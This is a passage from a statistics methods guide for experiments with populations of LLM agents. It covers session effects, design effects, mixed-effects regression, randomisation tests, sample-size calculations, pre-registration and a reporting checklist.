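Economists have the same problem with experimental sessions, in which a group of people take part together. *Session-effects in the laboratory* (Fréchette, 2012) describes an extreme case. In each round, players chose a whole number from 1 to 7, and their pay depended on their own number and the group's median. Any number was a good choice if everyone else chose it too. The first-round median differed between the 12 sessions, but within each session the median stayed the same for all ten rounds. In 11 sessions, every player chose that number in the last round. Someone who watched a single session would have seen near-perfect agreement on one number but learned little about which number the next group would settle on.

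Language models can behave in much the same way. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Cheng Qian, 2026), 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose a position from 0 to 15. (This is a different Qian from the one who studied leader elections.) One payment drew them towards position 12 and another towards position 0. With one combination of payments, the agents' average position was between 10 and 14.6 in seven runs and 0.3 in the eighth, although the runs differed only by chance. Each run supplied 240 choices, so a team that ran only the eighth would have had that many choices supporting the wrong conclusion.

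Fréchette calls these *dynamic* session effects because they develop from what happens during the session. A *static* session effect comes from something that stays the same throughout, such as the person who reads out the instructions.

### The design effect

A standard formula gives the cost of having similar agents in each run:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here *m* is the number of agents per run, and *r* is the correlation between agents in the same run, or roughly the share of variance that lies between runs. *r* is 0 when agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 when all agents in a run behave identically.

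Suppose a team tests two conditions in 50 runs each, with 20 agents per run and an *r* of 0.35. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.35 = 7.65, so the 2,000 agents are equivalent to about 261 independent ones. Treating all 2,000 as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of √7.65, or about 2.8.

Adding agents to each run barely helps. The team's 4,000 agents count as 273 independent agents when split into 100 runs of 40, but as 523 when split into 200 runs of 20. In the runs by Qian that ended so differently, the published spreads imply an *r* of about 0.95, so 20 agents provided little more information than one.

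Messages from one agent resemble each other too, so it's simplest to average each agent's messages before doing anything else. Duk Gyoo Kim (2022), in *Clustering standard errors at the "session" level*, illustrates the risk of treating such data as independent with ten invented observations, five per condition, that show no significant difference (p = 0.81). If each one is copied until there are 500, the same difference becomes significant (p = 0.049). Sending a model the same prompt fifty times at a temperature of zero is nearly the same as copying one response fifty times.

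### Comparisons within a run

The design effect of 7.65 applies when the conditions differ between runs, for example when all the agents use model A in half the runs and model B in the other half. If each run contains ten agents of each model, anything that shifts all the agents' behaviour equally in that run cancels out of the difference between A and B.

Suppose agents' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, again with an *r* of 0.35. With 50 all-A runs and 50 all-B runs, the difference between the models has a standard error of 1.24 points. With 100 mixed runs and the same total of 2,000 agents, the standard error is 0.36 points. The two designs measure somewhat different effects, because the first also includes spillover from the neighbours' model.

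The second figure is valid only if the gap between A and B is the same in every run, apart from random variation between agents. But B might start feuds in some runs and not in others. The safe procedure is to calculate one gap per run and use the spread of the 100 gaps to estimate the uncertainty.

That procedure also handles competition for a fixed total. If A agents and B agents compete for 1,000 comments, every extra comment for A is one fewer for B, so when A's total rises by 50, the gap grows by 100. An analysis that treats the two totals as independent will therefore understate the standard error of the gap by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. In a betting market that Qian ran with three agents, the best-informed one ended up with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs, so the other two agents' final wealth adds almost no information.

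### Should the run always be the unit?

Economists often allow for correlated observations by *clustering* standard errors, which means estimating uncertainty from the variation between groups of observations. They disagree about which groups to use. Kim examined 322 papers in one journal and found 40 that clustered by participant and 34 that clustered by session.

Fréchette considers clustering by session reasonable when the source of a session effect is unknown, but warns that its properties are uncertain in samples as small as those in most experiments. Kim argues against using it routinely. In an invented example with four sessions of six people, the difference between two treatments is far from significant with clustering by participant (t = 0.63) but highly significant with clustering by session (t = 4.43). This is because the session averages within each treatment happened to be very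 close together, which made the differences between people seem not to matter.

This is a good reason not to trust a standard error based on four runs. It's a weaker reason to ignore how observations are grouped by run when agents talk to each other, and Kim accepts clustering by session when an experiment relies on strong positive interactions within a session. A team using agents can also usually add more runs, whereas economists have to recruit people for every session.

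Even run averages are not always independent. If a company updates model B halfway through an experiment, the change affects all later runs. Fréchette makes the same point with an imaginary tall research assistant whose presence raises bids in every session they conduct. Those sessions remain correlated even after the data are averaged within each one. Researchers should therefore record the date of each run and include it in the analysis.

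### A regression with fixed and random terms

With only two models, one gap per run may be all the analysis a team needs. With several models, personas and seats, a mixed-effects regression can estimate a fuller version of the earlier equation:

outcome = average + model + persona + seat + model × persona + model × seat + persona × seat + run + wording + task + noise

The terms up to persona × seat are *fixed effects*, meaning that the regression estimates a separate number for each model, each persona and so on. The three products are interaction effects. If the design covers every combination, the team can add model × persona × seat.

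Run, wording and task are *random effects*. Nobody cares about run 37 for its own sake, so the regression treats the runs as draws from a larger set of possible runs and estimates how widely they vary. The same applies to the wordings of each persona prompt and to the tasks, such as different budgets for the committee to divide. In the statistical language R, the model looks like this:

`acts ~ model*persona + model*seat + persona*seat + (1 | run) + (1 + model | wording) + (1 + model | task)`

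The asterisks include both the separate effects and their interaction. The term `(1 | run)` allows the average level of aggression to vary between runs. The term `(1 + model | task)` allows both that level and the difference between models to vary between tasks. Leaving out the variation in the difference between models can greatly understate the uncertainty in a regression's estimates, and Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found that it can lead to "catastrophically inflated" rates of false positives.

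Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* which of these terms a design can support. If each model appears only once in a run, the regression can't separate a model's unusual behaviour in that run from ordinary noise. The two don't need to be separated, because both go into the noise term and count towards the standard error. If the software can't fit all the terms, Judd and colleagues suggest first dropping complicated interactions that are probably negligible.

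How the software codes the factors can change what the "model effect" means. In the version of the committee table where B commits 16 acts as strategist, B commits 2 more acts than A as mediator and 8 more as strategist. If the software treats the mediator as the baseline, it reports a model effect of 2. If it codes the two personas as −½ and +½, it reports the average, 5. Both are correct, but a reader needs to know which one the paper gives. Counts of rare acts usually need a regression that works with ratios instead of differences, and this can change the interaction effects.

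### Are the models a sample?

Fixed effects are right for models when the question is about those particular models. A team that wants to know whether Claude Opus 4.8 is more aggressive than Gemini 3.1 Pro has included every model it intends to discuss, and more runs will make its estimate of the difference more precise.

Suppose the team instead claims that reasoning models are more aggressive than other models. Its four reasoning models and four others are now samples from two larger groups, so the analysis should treat model as a random effect. If models within each group differ with a standard deviation of 3 acts, the estimated difference between the groups has a standard error of at least 3 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 2.1 acts, however many runs the team does. With 16 models per group, the minimum falls to 1.1 acts.

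Psychologists have made the opposite assumption for decades. They would show that people remembered one list of words better than another, test the difference across people, and draw conclusions about kinds of words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973, because the result might hold for other people but not for other words. Forster and Dickinson report in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* that the false positive rate can, in extreme cases, be at least ten times the intended rate, so a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them at least half the time. In 2012, Judd, Westfall and Kenny wrote in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that the problem was still largely ignored.

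In their speaking-order experiment, Xu and colleagues treated the 40 combinations of model pair and question set as their observations and checked the effect with three simple tests and a mixed-effects regression. The advantage of speaking first appeared in all four analyses, so it is unlikely to be due to one model pair or one question set. But the stronger model always came from Google, so no analysis of these data can show how much a stronger model from another company would gain.

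Researchers also don't choose models at random. Several may come from one company or share training data, so eight models may provide less information than eight independent ones would.

Tasks and wordings are easier to sample. Suppose the gap between A and B varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 2 acts and between runs of the same task with a standard deviation of 4. If 100 runs reuse five tasks, the average gap has a standard error of √(4/5 + 16/100), or 0.98. If each of the 100 runs has a new task, the standard error is √(4/100 + 16/100), or 0.45. Judd and colleagues give this as a general result, but note that psychologists often can't find enough materials. That limit doesn't apply to a team that can generate a hundred budgets in an afternoon.

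### Reshuffling the models

A regression relies on assumptions about how the noise behaves, which are hard to check with few runs. A randomisation test relies only on how the team assigned the models. It starts from the hypothesis that it made no difference which model got which role. If so, every agent's behaviour would have been the same under any other assignment, and the team can work out what its results would have looked like:

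1. Choose a summary of the results, such as the difference between A's average and B's.
2. List all the assignments that the team could have drawn.
3. Keep the recorded behaviour of each role as it is, relabel the models according to each assignment in turn, and recalculate the summary.
4. Count the share of assignments that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value.

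Suppose a team predicts that A will be the least aggressive of four models, followed by B, C and D. It draws one of the 24 possible assignments of models to roles at random and records 2, 4, 7 and 11 aggressive acts from A, B, C and D, in the predicted order. Only one of the 24 assignments fits the prediction this well, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042, which is the smallest this single run could give. If the team had drawn from only the four assignments in a rotation, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/4.

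More runs quickly lower this limit if the team makes a new draw for each one:

| Assignments the team draws from | One run | Two runs | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (a coin flip) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Four rotations | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| All 24 | 0.042 | 0.0017 | 0.00007 |

The smallest possible p-value is higher for some questions. If the team only compares A with B, swapping C and D changes nothing, so every result occurs at least twice among the 24 assignments and the smallest p-value from one run is 2/24, or 0.083. With many runs, there are too many assignments to list, but a random sample of perhaps 10,000 is enough.

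The reshuffling has to match how the team assigned the models. If the team assigned one model to each town, it has to reshuffle whole towns, not individual agents. An example from Fréchette has three sessions in each of two conditions, with averages of 4, 5 and 6 in one and 7, 8 and 9 in the other. There are 20 ways to divide six sessions into two groups of three, and two of them separate the three lowest averages from the three highest, so the p-value is 0.10. An ordinary t-test on the 12 individual observations gives about 0.16. Fréchette uses the example to show that analysing session averages isn't always more cautious than analysing individual observations.

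When a study uses the same assignment in every run, as the mixed town of Emergence World did, no other assignment was possible, so there is nothing to reshuffle and the p-value is 1 whatever the results.

### A sample-size calculation

How many runs does the budget committee need? Suppose A and B take the two ordinary members' seats, one with the mediator prompt and one with the strategist prompt, and that:

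- the smallest difference worth detecting is 2 aggressive acts per 100 turns
- each member's count varies at random with a standard deviation of 3
- each run also raises or lowers both members' counts together, with a standard deviation of 2
- the strategist prompt adds 6 acts
- the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference

For a gap measured once per run, the standard formula is

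runs = 7.85 × variance of the gap / (difference to detect)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which follows from the last assumption. The effect of the run cancels out of the gap, which leaves a variance of 3² + 3² = 18. The team needs 7.85 × 18 / 4 = 35.3 runs, or 36 if each model is to have each persona equally often. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| What the team wants to detect | Runs |
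|---|---|
| A difference of 2 acts between A and B, with both in every run | 36 |
| The same, but leaving persona out of the analysis | 106 |
| A difference of 2 acts between runs with two A members and runs with two B members | 68 |
| The strategist prompt adding 2 acts more to B than to A | 268 |

Leaving out the persona nearly triples the number of runs needed, because the gap then varies between +8 and −4 depending on which model is the strategist. The interaction effect in the last row takes the most runs to estimate. The team has to compare the members' total in runs where B is the strategist with their total in runs where A is, so differences between runs no longer cancel out. A team that plans 36 runs should therefore not report "no interaction" just because it didn't find one.

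These figures depend heavily on the assumed standard deviations, which a team can estimate from a pilot. But an estimate from ten pilot runs is uncertain, and the number of runs it suggests could easily be double or half what the team needs. Comparing more models also requires more runs. Four models make six pairs, and if none of the models really differ, testing each pair at the 5% level gives about a one in five chance of at least one false positive. Dividing the 5% by six keeps that chance to at most 5%, but requires about 50% more runs.

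### A few long runs or many short ones?

Suppose the team can run 10,000 turns per condition. With the same standard deviations, the standard error of a member's rate of aggressive acts is 0.36 if the team divides the turns into 100 runs of 100, 0.70 if it uses ten runs of 1,000, and 2.0 if it uses a single run of 10,000. With only one run, the team couldn't estimate the variation between runs, and a standard error calculated from the turns alone would be only 0.3.

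Short runs can miss slow changes, though. In Emergence World, Claude's quarrel as the Risk Researcher began on day 10, so a three-day run would have ended before it. In the ADHD experiment, the agents' symptoms faded between turns 6 and 18. A team studying changes like these has to pay for several runs, each long enough for the changes to happen.

Splitting a large population into small ones can also change the result. Fréchette simulated players who choose between two options and pick the second only if more than 60% of their past partners did. About 40% of players pick the second option in the first round. By round ten, nobody picks it in a very large population, but 2% of players still do in groups of 16 and 17% do in groups of four, because early luck matters more in a small group, as in the naming game. Replacing one group of 16 with four groups of four therefore provides more independent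 observations, but it also changes the process being studied.

Continuing many copies of one saved conversation, as suggested earlier for bargaining games, has a similar limit. Fifty continuations give a precise estimate of how a model responds at that point in that conversation, but they all share the same history. To estimate how the model responds in general, the team needs saved points from many separate runs.

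### Deciding in advance

A team that collects data on several models, personas and outcomes can usually find some difference that looks significant. It can also get a false positive by stopping as soon as its p-value falls below 0.05. If there is no real difference and the team checks after every tenth run, this will happen by run 100 about 19% of the time. Pre-registration, which means publishing the predictions, the number of runs and the analysis before collecting the data, helps prevent both problems.

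Qian's experiment is a thorough example, although it used only one model and so doesn't compare models. Qian recorded the predictions, the range of results that would count as a success, and the rules for a verdict in a public, dated history of file changes before the runs they applied to. One prediction was that the difference in how fast two agents' wealth grew in a betting market would equal the difference in how much they knew, to within 0.05 nats (a unit of information; one coin toss is worth 0.69). The largest deviation was 0.046, so the prediction passed.

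Another prediction was that agents would respond smoothly to the payments that drew them towards positions 0 and 12. The theory applied only if the agents stayed spread out, and Qian had required a variance of at least 5.31. In 72 runs the variance never exceeded 4.85, because the agents nearly always gathered in one place. Under the rules, this meant the experiment couldn't answer the question. Without the rules, it would have been tempting to fit a curve anyway, or to present the gathering as what the theory predicted.

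The plan didn't anticipate everything. One test needed a measure of noise from runs in which the agents stayed spread out, but they didn't in any run, so Qian reported the test as inconclusive instead of inventing a new measure. In the first version of the betting market, only 36% of the agents' answers were readable, because the rest ran out of space before stating a bet. The software replaced the missing bets with even ones, and these replacements produced the changes in wealth. Qian fixed the instructions, recorded the change and reran only the affected parts. Because that decision came after the first results were in, readers have to judge whether it was reasonable, and they can use the record to do so. Even with a public record, they can't rule out unreported earlier trials.

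The whole project, which made more than 43,000 calls to the model, cost only $138.76. A team comparing several models could register the same things, along with either the list of assignments or the rule and random seed for drawing them.

### A reporting checklist

A paper on a mixed population should let readers see which comparisons its design supports and repeat the analysis themselves. It should include:

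- *Assignment table*: which model had which persona prompt and seat in every run, and how the researchers chose or drew the assignments.
- *Versions*: the exact identifier of each model and the dates of its runs.
- *Settings*: temperature, reasoning mode, tool format, context limit and any limit on the length of answers, listed separately for each model. This includes settings that a company doesn't let users change. Qian, for example, reports that the provider rejected any temperature setting.
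- *Prompts*: the full text of every persona wording, the tasks, and what agents were told about their own and others' models.
- *Exclusions*: how many runs the researchers started, how many they discarded and why, with counts of refusals, errors and unreadable answers for each model. Qian mentions even about three runs that two computers had both carried out during a change of machine, and which version counted.
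- *Analysis*: the planned number of runs, the main comparison, the unit of observation, and every departure from the plan.
- *Results for each cell*: the average, the spread and the number of runs for every combination of model, persona and seat, with empty cells marked as empty.
- *Data*: a file with one row per agent per run, so that others can calculate gaps within runs or reshuffle the models.
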